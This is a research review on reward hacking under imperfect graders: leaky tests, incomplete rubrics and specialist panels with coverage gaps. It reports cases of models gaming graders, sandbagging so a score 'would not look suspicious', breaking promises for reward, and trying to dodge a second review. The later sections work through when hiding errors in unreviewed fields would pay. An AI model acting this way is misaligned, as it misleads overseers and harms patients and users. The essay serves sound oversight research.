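In most experiments so far, the researchers deliberately modified either the grader or the policy. Zhang instead used programming tests that developers already train on, with their existing gaps. Zhang trained one group of models with rewards from the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and another with rewards from a larger set, about 105 per task. Both groups had the same tasks, starting model and computing budget. Zhang registered the main analysis before running it.

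The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. Both groups improved, and on new tasks judged by the larger tests, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind the others (90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Some of the extra reward did go to wrong answers, since about 48% of the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the larger ones were really wrong. Many of the rest failed because of defects in the larger tests.

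The share of these false positives was at its usual level from the first steps of training and didn't grow. It also stayed level in 800-step follow-up runs with two other models, although the follow-up could have missed a modest rise in one of them. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output when sampled, so training seems to have left existing mistakes in place without teaching new ones.

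This is less reassuring for groups in which no correct program passes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only incorrect programs. That had no measurable effect on these models over 400 steps.

A likely reason is that the errors had little in common. In the largest source of them, all 55 programs that were really wrong differed from one another. Learning to write one of them doesn't help a model on the next task, whereas a polite word or a stray symbol can earn a reward on any task. The other reason is the tie described earlier, in which a wrong program that passes alongside a right one earns the same reward. Zhang makes no claim beyond models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tasks a few lines long.

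In their survey, Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by distinguishing errors that a policy can trigger from those it can't. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors tied to particular questions, which the policy can't trigger, gradually lower accuracy or stay contained. They put the leaky tests in this last group.

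Their scheme explains several results that seem to contradict each other. One group of researchers found that a model trained with 40% of its rewards reversed at random still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another group concluded that noisy data is destructive after replacing correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. This lowered its score by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Both conclusions can be true because the two groups introduced different kinds of error. Nobody can yet predict how much random error a model will tolerate, and one model from the Llama family collapsed with only 30% of its rewards reversed.

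Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. Researchers usually learn whether the policy can do this by watching what happens, so the explanation will always fit the outcome. Exposure is valuable because Lyu and colleagues measured it before training, so its predictions could have been wrong.

The survey also contains evidence that models can find a grader's mistakes without planted flaws or seeded habits. In one study, a model trained against an ordinary AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly by giving empty answers. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the same short opening phrase. The uneventful control runs of Lyu and colleagues therefore don't generalize to every pairing of model and judge. The survey isn't a broad sample either, since 44 of its 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model,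 mostly on mathematics.

### From one grader to a panel

No published study seems to have trained a model against several specialists with separate fields. The closest is the automated workflow search by Yin and colleagues, but it adjusted how existing models worked together instead of training one. Its panel also had no coverage gap to exploit.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model against several AI judges at once, on medical and scientific questions. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best single judge. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge on two benchmarks. But these judges all apply the same written criteria to the whole answer. On a panel of specialists, a veto normally shows up as strong disagreement, because one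 person objects and the others are silent, so ignoring such answers would discard much of what the panel knows.

The experiments with single graders still suggest that when a panel misses an error, training can reinforce it only if the model already makes it occasionally. A gap is harmless while the model never makes the errors it would let through, as with the programming word that one model never wrote. That may change if developers later fine-tune the model on new data. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on another model's answers, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

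Since no specialist vetoes an escaping error, its acceptance rate is 1 and its exposure is how often the model makes it. Suppose a model writes 256 treatment plans per step, and 5% of them contain a mistake in a field that nobody covers. About 13 of these mistakes pass at every step. If 5% of the plans instead contain a dangerous dose, and the cardiologist overlooks one in ten, about 1.3 pass, so the escaping error has ten times the exposure.

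Mistakes that get past a panel may also occur naturally much more often than the patterns in the experiment with 14 patterns, where the policy produced one of them once in about 9,000 answers. Those patterns were crude, and any specialist would veto a treatment plan that consisted of a stray symbol. The mistakes that get past a panel look like ordinary medical advice. The worst AI system that Wu and colleagues tested gave potentially severely harmful advice in about a quarter of cases, and most of these errors were omissions. A panel might have caught some of them.

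Training reinforces an error only if it scores better than the average answer in its group, so high exposure alone isn't enough. The earlier analysis treated right answers and escaping errors as tied because both earn the full reward, but a policy can't choose to be right. On the hard mathematics questions, the starting policy's honest attempts succeeded about 17% of the time, while some faulty patterns passed more than 60% of the time regardless of the question, so training favored those patterns.

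An omission doesn't replace an honest attempt in this way. A plan without follow-up advice still has to get the heart drug right, and leaving out the advice makes it only slightly more likely to pass, because there is less for a specialist to veto wrongly. Most interface errors are similar, and they also depend on the particular patient, just as the wrong programs in the leaky tests depended on the task. Zhang's flat results are probably the better guide to these errors.

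A system that always answers D when the panel has no specialist for D is the closer parallel to the patterns that became common. For example, a model that cannot work out what is wrong with a patient could name a disease outside every panel member's field. That answer looks respectable and passes for any patient, and it gains the most reward on the hardest cases, where honest attempts usually fail. Nobody would need to seed this behavior either, because such diseases are sometimes the right answer and the model would already name them now and then. No one has run this experiment, but it needs only a multiple-choice test with a known answer key and a panel missing one specialist.

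## What happens to faults that no grader is asked about?

Several groups have trained models against incomplete rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. A medical rubric might require an answer to list three symptoms, name the usual treatment and advise the patient to see a doctor. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

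Each criterion in a rubric covers one aspect of the answer, just as each specialist covers one field, and a fault can fall outside all of them. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital of France, so an answer that places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The grader presumably knows where Paris is, but no criterion covers the continent. Specialists, by contrast, let an error through because they lack the knowledge to object. In neither case does the fault lower the policy's reward, which makes rubric training the closest tested equivalent of a panel with a coverage gap.

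### Graders that misapply the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways rubric training can go wrong. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

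Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, acted as reference judges, and their verdicts had no effect on training. On answers from the original model, the strong grader agreed with the majority of these judges on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak grader.

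The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. On a panel, these would be mistakes within the specialists' own fields. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

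### An accurate grader and an incomplete rubric

For the other problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one that the strong grader had trained on medical questions. When the reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers on a scale of 1 to 7 (the changes come from unrounded scores):

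| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall quality fell with both graders, but less with the stronger one. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

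The rubrics' contents probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. People can list what a good answer should include far more easily than every way it might mislead. The result also resembles the theorem about omitted attributes, since the reward barely covered conciseness, which fell the most.

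Some faults became more common even though the rubrics covered them. Constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules, carried only about 5% of the weight, and the share of them that the model met fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them if it saw only the question. In the weak-grader runs, this difference stopped shrinking around when the reference judges stopped seeing progress. But the signal only compares the policy's behavior with and without the rubric, so it cannot directly detect a fault that the rubric omits. In the strong-grader runs, the signal kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

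### How far to trust the comparison

The judges who worked without a rubric were not entirely neutral. They had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This preference is sensible in medicine, but it puts the kind of answer that rubric training produces at a disadvantage.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than measuring their rate, so a longer answer would score worse even if the same share of its claims were wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but there was almost no correlation between the criteria met and the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The correctness score may therefore be lower because the model makes more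 claims, rather than because each claim is more likely to be wrong.

All the reference judges are AI models and may share blind spots with one another and with the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion, not on which of two answers was better overall. Judgments of overall quality can vary a lot. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two AI judges compared an untrained model with a rubric-trained one without seeing a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 94%. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

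Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run in each of the four main settings, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They did not add the missing criteria and train again, which would directly test whether the omissions caused the decline. They found closer agreement on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, where 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and unwanted content. Judges with and without the rubric chose the same model on 58.5% of those questions, compared with 27.8% of the original ones. This fits their explanation, but HealthBench also had different questions, and different people wrote its criteria.

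### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the reward adding up criteria, which lets a model that misses the most important decision make up the points with advice nobody requested. In one case, a model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

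The proposed fix, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

The table compares several rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Scores for trained models are averages over three runs.

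| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. So the way criteria are combined into a score matters, at least in medicine. A grader that read the original list and gave one overall score did as well as the full method (36.7), so strict grouping isn't essential. But even the full method recovered less than 40% of the loss. Some of the remaining difference may be unimportant, because the untrained model scored well partly by giving cautious answers that failed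 most of the coverage criteria.

A veto panel already prevents strength in one area from making up for a failure in another, which is what grouping is meant to do. If the nephrologist vetoes a plan, an excellent cardiac section cannot restore the reward. To the extent that the decline in rubric training comes from trading one criterion against another, it should not occur with a veto panel.

Faults that no grader is asked about would carry over. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. When the same criteria were grouped, this edit lowered the reward by only 1.4 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. With failure clauses, it lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

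### Vetoes may favor saying less

Rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, while vetoes only punish errors, so the two could push a model in opposite directions. Suppose each claim in a treatment plan independently has a 3% chance of drawing a veto. A plan with 30 claims then passes 40% of the time, and one with 5 claims passes 86% of the time. A model trained with this veto would learn to make fewer claims, so we could not reliably predict its behavior from the long answers that rubric training produces.

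In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a reward that only punishes errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give detailed answers to factual questions. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. In one version, the reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number the evidence supported.

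Training raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to facts that were correct but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Lawyers checking only for legal errors would have found nothing to veto.

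The trained model didn't become terse, however. Its answers contained 30.0 supported facts on average, up from 23.5. This may be partly because the extra 1 in the formula's denominator favors longer answers. One correct claim earns 1/2, while fifty earn 50/51. A reward of 1 for any answer without a veto lacks that extra 1, so it could favor brevity more strongly.

When training also rewarded answers that an AI judge preferred to the original model's, the win rate rose to 54.4% and the share of supported claims fell only slightly, to 68.1%. Rewarding detail instead made the problem worse. The share of supported claims reached 74.5%, but the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the model added more general facts.

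A model can also avoid errors by being vague, and AI graders sometimes reward this even when the criteria require specifics. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gives it credit anyway.

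To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had another model remove everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. These graders made mistakes, but a veto panel could pass the same vague answer without making any. "Guidelines differ between regions" is true, so a specialist can object to it only if the organizer also counts unhelpful answers as wrong.

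Nobody has trained a model against vetoes alone, so it is unclear whether such a model would write less, become vague or drift off the subject. The long answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found are the result least likely to carry over to it. But it probably could still lose quality in whatever respect the reward doesn't measure.

### Can a repair reach an unlisted fault?

The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can't catch a fault that none of them mentions, as the example of the needless test showed. The failure clauses can, but only if the model that wrote them covered that fault in advance. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs.

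*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion reliably earns a reward. All answers to a question in the same step are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps them comparable. The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge scored them on other benchmarks with different criteria.

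With no criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In medicine, the only domain where this was tested, dropping about 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together gave scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria independently.

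The gains in medicine are uncertain. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran one of their dropout settings twice, with the 4-billion-parameter medical model and half the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the first run's 3-point gain did not recur. Dropout mainly slows the decline and does little to raise the peak. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, well above the late average with dropout, so stopping at the peak would have worked better, but finding it takes a better judge than the training grader.

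Dropout cannot directly penalize a fault that no criterion covers, because the fault does not affect the reward whichever criteria remain. It could still reduce such a fault if it comes with a shortcut. For example, late in training without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model filled every answer to the length limit, largely with headings and placeholder lists. If dropout lowers the reward for such templates, it may also remove some of the padding that no criterion forbids.

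Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises the criteria as the policy's errors appear. After each stage of training, a model reads the policy's answers and rewrites ambiguous criteria. A revision takes effect only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a set of reference judgments and a separate review confirms that the requirement is unchanged. MetaRubric also gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often.

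On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Most of that gain may not depend on changing the rubric, because the best of three other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric for each model. Switching off parts of the method is a better test. When the rubric kept its original wording and weights, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.17 points lower on the hardest HealthBench questions than the 13.0% it reached with the full method. Each configuration had only one run.

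Because every revision must preserve the original requirement, these revisions cannot add a criterion for something new. Another part of MetaRubric might reach an unlisted fault. The grader also judges the whole answer, and the rubric part of the reward is

min(rubric score, support) × (1 + Q)/2

where support measures how well the evidence backs the answer's claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a rubric score of 0.9, support of 0.6 and a Q of 0.5 earns 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. An unsupported claim can therefore lower the reward even if no criterion mentions its subject. Fan and Yoon didn't test this ability separately. Removing the cap on support, along with the evidence checks on individual criteria, cost 1.22 points on the HealthBench questions.

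Developers can also add criteria once a new fault appears. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to carry out research, criticizes fixed rubrics because they don't adapt to new behavior. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu's method keeps writing rules against new forms of reward hacking during training. This can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but only after the model being trained produces it and the system detects it.

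RubricArmor, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to find faults that a rubric misses before the rubric is used in training. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, grading with the original rubrics identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the revised rubrics. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, the revised rubrics reached 71.7%. Writing a concrete bad answer therefore seems more useful than asking a model to criticize its own rubric.

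Of these repairs, RubricArmor is the most likely to find a fault that no person has thought of, because the attacker has to find one. It still relies on a judge that can recognize the fault in a complete answer. Rubrics often omit errors that a capable judge would notice, such as the claim that Paris is in Asia. But if an error lies in a true coverage gap, an attacker might produce it and nobody on the panel could confirm that it was wrong.

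## Could a model aim for the gaps on purpose?

In RubricArmor, researchers instruct the attacking model to search for bad answers that earn full marks. A model under review might search for them without being told to. Yin and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that strategic behavior can make oversight methods produce a false sense of safety. Their accuracy formula would not reveal such behavior, because a system that always answers D when nobody covers D gets a perfect estimate whether or not it chose D strategically.

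### Four explanations for one error

Suppose a cardiologist and a nephrologist review an AI's treatment plans, and nobody on the panel knows about hormones. One plan contains the wrong dose of a thyroid drug, and neither specialist vetoes it.

The error may be due to chance. If the model makes mistakes in every field and the specialists veto the ones about hearts and kidneys, the mistakes that remain will be about hormones. This filtering alone would leave all the errors in the one unreviewed field, which would look suspicious to an organizer who saw only the plans that passed.

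Training may also have reinforced the error because it kept passing review. In that case, the model would make the same error whoever was on the panel, even an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist).

A third possibility is that the model learns to answer differently for different reviewers. If it trained with several panels, and careless thyroid doses lowered its reward only when the prompt mentioned an endocrinologist, it could learn to be careful with doses only when that word appears. It could learn this without recognizing any particular dose as wrong. In a related result, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to treat susceptible users differently from others.

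Deliberate evasion also requires the model to recognize that the dose is wrong, or at least that it is guessing, to work out that nobody on the panel can tell, and to give the dose for that reason.

The thyroid dose looks the same in all four cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for programming tasks, between cheating and reasoning about reward. A model can cheat through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about how it earns reward, while another may reason about its reward constantly and still behave well.

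### How a partial view rewards looking good

A model can mislead its reviewers without planning to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. The paper assumes that the person comparing outputs sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest.

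In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log without errors may mean that an installation failed silently or that the assistant never tried it. If the person gives too little weight to the chance of a silent failure, hiding errors earns more reward than an honest attempt. In a small simulation, the trained assistant switched between hiding errors and normal installation exactly where the theory predicted.

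Let G be the true value of an outcome and G_obs the value that the person estimates from what they can see. Averaged over everything a policy does, these become J and J_obs. Training on the person's judgments maximizes J_obs. Lang and colleagues split the difference into two averages: E⁺, the amount by which the person overestimates outcomes, and E⁻, the amount by which they underestimate them. So

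J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is best, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better partly by making people overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

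The theorem assumes a single evaluator, but the organizer of a panel is in a similar position, since they see only the vetoes. Suppose the AI can diagnose either heart disease, which would be right 70% of the time, or a rare hormonal disease, which would be right 20% of the time. A right diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The cardiologist can judge the heart diagnosis perfectly, so the organizer values it correctly, at 0.7 on average. Nobody can judge the hormonal diagnosis, so the organizer values it at b, the probability they assign to such a diagnosis being right.

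Training favors the hormonal diagnosis whenever b is above 0.7. If the organizer treats silence as approval, b is 1, and the AI learns to give this diagnosis, which is right 20% of the time, instead of one that is right 70% of the time. E⁺ rises from 0 to 0.8, which is deceptive inflation.

Overjustification can happen on the same panel. Suppose a correct heart plan is worth 1, but the cardiologist has doubts about it and rates it 0.8. An unnecessary test would settle those doubts but lower the plan's value to the patient by 0.1. The cardiologist would then rate the plan at its true value of 0.9. Training favors the plan with the test because 0.9 is higher than 0.8, so the AI learns to order unnecessary tests to reassure the cardiologist.

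Setting b to 0.2 would avoid the bad hormonal diagnoses, but the organizer would need someone who can judge those diagnoses to know that 0.2 is correct. The correct value also changes with the policy. If the AI starts to name the hormonal disease whenever it is unsure, each such diagnosis becomes less credible. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved could estimate its average value without observing anything, though they consider this unrealistic.

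The panel can't tell right hormonal diagnoses from wrong ones, so both earn the same reward even with the correct b. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Feedback from a person with a known, partial view may fit several accounts of what that person values, and no amount of feedback can then separate them. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, accounting for the person's partial view led to the best behavior in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

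Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition does not require intent, so a policy shaped by reinforcement alone can meet it. The theory therefore explains why a panel with a gap might reward misleading answers, but it does not establish whether the model knows they are misleading.

Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence of such behavior with human reviewers. In that study, training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them. With more time, they might have caught some of these answers, so the result may apply more to hurried reviewers than to ones who lack the knowledge.

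### What deliberate evasion requires

An error counts as deliberate evasion only if the model recognizes that the answer is wrong, knows or infers who will review it, gains from having it accepted, and can place the error where those reviewers are unlikely to catch it. Recent models partly show each of these abilities, mostly in programming.

Recognizing a wrong answer seems the easiest condition to meet when the model knows the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted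 a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

On questions where people need a panel, however, the model may not have the right answer either, and it can't deliberately place an error in a gap if it hasn't detected the error. But it may detect that it is guessing, which is enough for it to favor a guess that nobody can check.

Knowing who will review the answer is harder. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its o3 model reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during a stage of training before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In at least one test, the model reasoned more about oversight even though its reasoning did not get longer overall.

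The models were often wrong about their reviewers. They attributed tests to organizations that weren't involved, and sometimes recognized a test but misjudged which behavior it rewarded. In real use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. But a panel's organizer may tell the model who the reviewers are, and a model in training could infer this from the answers they veto. Some models also look for this kind of information. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use its submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests.

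A model's output does not always show when the model is taking a grader into account. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 examines this more closely, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Researchers checked the results with a second method because the tool sometimes produces false output. Most of the awareness they found was passive, meaning the model seemed to expect a grade but didn't act on it. In some cases it seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader, almost always in programming exercises that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training.

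When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model earned less reward and was less likely to praise its own conduct, flag minor decisions as judgment calls, or announce that it was following instructions. They saw changes mainly in how the model presented its work, rather than in its solutions. They also found little grader awareness in transcripts from internal use. These measurements come from a different version of the model, and Anthropic cautions that the final version could differ significantly.

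Adjusting tone for a grader is very different from hiding a wrong thyroid dose. The same document describes a case closer to a real attempt to escape review, in which the model tried to claim that a human had written its code so that it could avoid a second review. The model acted on something it had learned about the review process, but it was trying to avoid a reviewer rather than exploit what a reviewer didn't know.

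### Does the grader's approval change what models do?

A model's reasoning about its grader matters less if it doesn't affect the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started.

Højmark and colleagues tested the effect directly by teaching two copies of the same model opposite things about their grader. They fine-tuned the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described company leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded completing the task by any means. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

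| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version often stated its reasons, and sometimes broke the promise even while acknowledging the conflict. This is strong evidence that its behavior depended on what it thought would earn reward. Both versions predate safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The experiment also had only one grader, whose preference was known, whereas a model facing a panel would have to work out what several reviewers don't know.

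Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three copies of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leaders. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the same open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. On a harmless choice of programming style, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. Training that rewards exploiting one grader may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

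### Why not just answer correctly?

A model capable of all this could often give the right answer instead. If the panel would accept that answer, it earns the full reward with no risk of a veto. Aiming for a gap has an advantage only if the model can't find the right answer, predicts that the specialists would wrongly veto it, or has some other goal that is served by getting the wrong answer accepted.

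By a rough calculation, an honest attempt passes review much less often when the question is hard. Suppose specialists veto 10% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers in their own fields. On an easy question, an honest attempt is right 95% of the time and passes 86% of the time. On a hard question, it is right 17% of the time and passes about 24% of the time.

The model could instead choose an answer in a field that it believes nobody covers. A wrong answer there always passes if the model is right about the gap, but only 10% of the time if a specialist does cover the field. On the easy question, evasion earns more reward only if the model is more than 84% sure of the gap. On the hard question, 15% is enough. So the objection is strong for easy questions but weak for hard ones, where even a vague idea of who is on the panel could make evasion worthwhile.

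The calculation assumes that reward is all the model gains. A model with a goal of its own might want a particular wrong answer accepted, and the right answer would not serve that goal. There is little evidence of this in current models. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found that it worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, in each case while trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. But monitoring is also a form of review, so successful evasion would not appear in these figures.

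The model also can't move many errors into a field where they would go unnoticed. If it doesn't know which heart drug to prescribe, a mistake about the patient's thyroid won't hide that from the cardiologist. The model has more freedom when it can change the whole answer, as with a diagnosis, or leave out the difficult part. It also has to predict what each specialist knows beyond their own field. A model that expected a cardiologist to know nothing about kidneys might be caught by one who had heard of the "triple whammy".

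Models are nevertheless getting better at some of the necessary skills. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A more capable model would also make fewer errors that it needs to hide, so it is unclear whether deliberate evasion will become more or less common as models improve.

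### A test that changes the panel

Researchers could separate the four explanations by giving a model the same questions several times and changing only the reviewers it is told about. The questions would span several fields and have answers the researchers already know. One version of the prompt would name a cardiologist and a nephrologist as the reviewers, and another would name a cardiologist and an endocrinologist. The researchers would record every answer before any specialist could veto it, because vetoes alone would make the surviving errors cluster in the gap.

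For each field, the main result would be

shift = error rate without a specialist − error rate with a specialist

where "with" and "without" refer only to what the model has been told. If errors move toward whichever field has no reviewer, the shift is positive.

| Explanation | Expected shift | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | errors are no more common in fields that the training panel missed |
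| Reinforcement | none | errors became more common in those fields during training |
| Learned habit | positive for familiar panels | the shift fades when the panel or the wording is new |
| Deliberate evasion | positive, even for new panels | the model recognizes the errors as wrong or as guesses |

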